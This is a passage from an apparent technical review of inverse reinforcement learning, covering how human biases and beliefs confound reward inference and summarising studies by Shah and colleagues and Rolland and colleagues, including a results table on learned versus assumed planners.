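Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a person's reward and beliefs about the environment together. They point out that an analyst otherwise can't distinguish a high reward from false optimism. Their prior favours beliefs that predict the recorded outcomes well, and a setting controls how strongly it does so. They say this reduces the ambiguity "to some extent". With a strong setting, the model would assume that the commuters know the real risk of a jam and would make the same mistake about the river.

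### Learning biases from several tasks

If people make the same mistakes in every task, several tasks might reveal what those mistakes are. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this by training a neural network to imitate the planner. A planner that stays the same across tasks still leaves the reversed explanation open, so they also assumed either that the analyst knows the reward in some tasks or that people are close to optimal. Under the second assumption, they first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted it to the demonstrations.

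They used 8,000 demonstrations in random 14-by-14 grids. Some simulated demonstrators were optimal, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or wrong about risks. Each type had a version with random noise and one without. The table shows the share of the maximum reward an agent collected by planning optimally for the inferred reward, averaged over six types of demonstrator.

| Assumption about the planner | Without noise | With noise |
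|---|---|---|
| Learned, with known rewards in 7,000 tasks | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Fixed as optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Fixed as softmax | 75% | 85% |
| Fixed, with exact planning instead of a network | 96% | 48% |
| Learned, with no near-optimal start | −4% | −4% |

Learning the planner was safer than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs this benefit. Their conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise, but exact planning with a fixed assumption did far worse than learning the planner on the noisy ones.

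The last row supports Armstrong and Mindermann. For optimal demonstrators, a version that started near optimal predicted 62.8% of actions in new grids, and the same version without that start predicted 63.0%. But the rewards they inferred were worth 86% and −4% of the maximum, respectively, a difference that testing predictions on held-out behaviour would not have revealed.

This approach suits situations where people face similar tasks and the analyst can set some of the rewards, for instance by paying participants in an experiment. The tasks with known rewards can establish how people plan, and the hierarchical model's population prior can carry that information over to tasks with unknown rewards. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, and their tests used only simulated people.

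A known bias can even help an analyst infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whatever the rewards are. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so only the optimist's choice shows which reward is larger.

### Other evidence about goals

An analyst can also ask people what they want. A commuter with reward X would nearly always prefer a clear motorway to a jam, whereas one with reward Z would be indifferent, so a few questions would distinguish the two rewards, which years of observed trips could not do. But answering is also a kind of behaviour, so the analyst has to assume that people usually name the option they prefer, and false beliefs can affect their answers as well as their driving.

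Armstrong and Mindermann consider inferring what people want from how they make decisions internally. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money or want to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimates her chances from the cards, she probably wants the money. If she assesses Bob's confidence and calls when she expects to lose, she probably wants to please him. This works only if we can tell which parts of her decision procedure represent cards and which represent confidence, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

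### When the ambiguity does no harm

An assistant that acts on the commuter's usual roads does not need to know whether the reward is X or Z, because the same choice is best under both. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether this holds in a new environment. Any reward that fits the observed policies will lead to an optimal policy there if and only if watching another person with the same reward in that environment would not narrow down the reward further. The test again compares matrix ranks.

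In a grid with changing winds, observing four people under different wind patterns was enough to plan optimally for other patterns, even though the reward was still not identified. The investment model also passed the test when the researchers made productivity much more variable. The commuter's roadworks fail it, because seeing a commuter there would distinguish X from Z.

The test assumes that the analyst has the right model of how people choose. The reversed explanation is harmless for someone who only wants to predict traffic, since a population with reward X and c = 1 behaves just like one with reward −X and c = −1. But an assistant that acts on the reversed reward would choose the commuter's worst road instead of the best.
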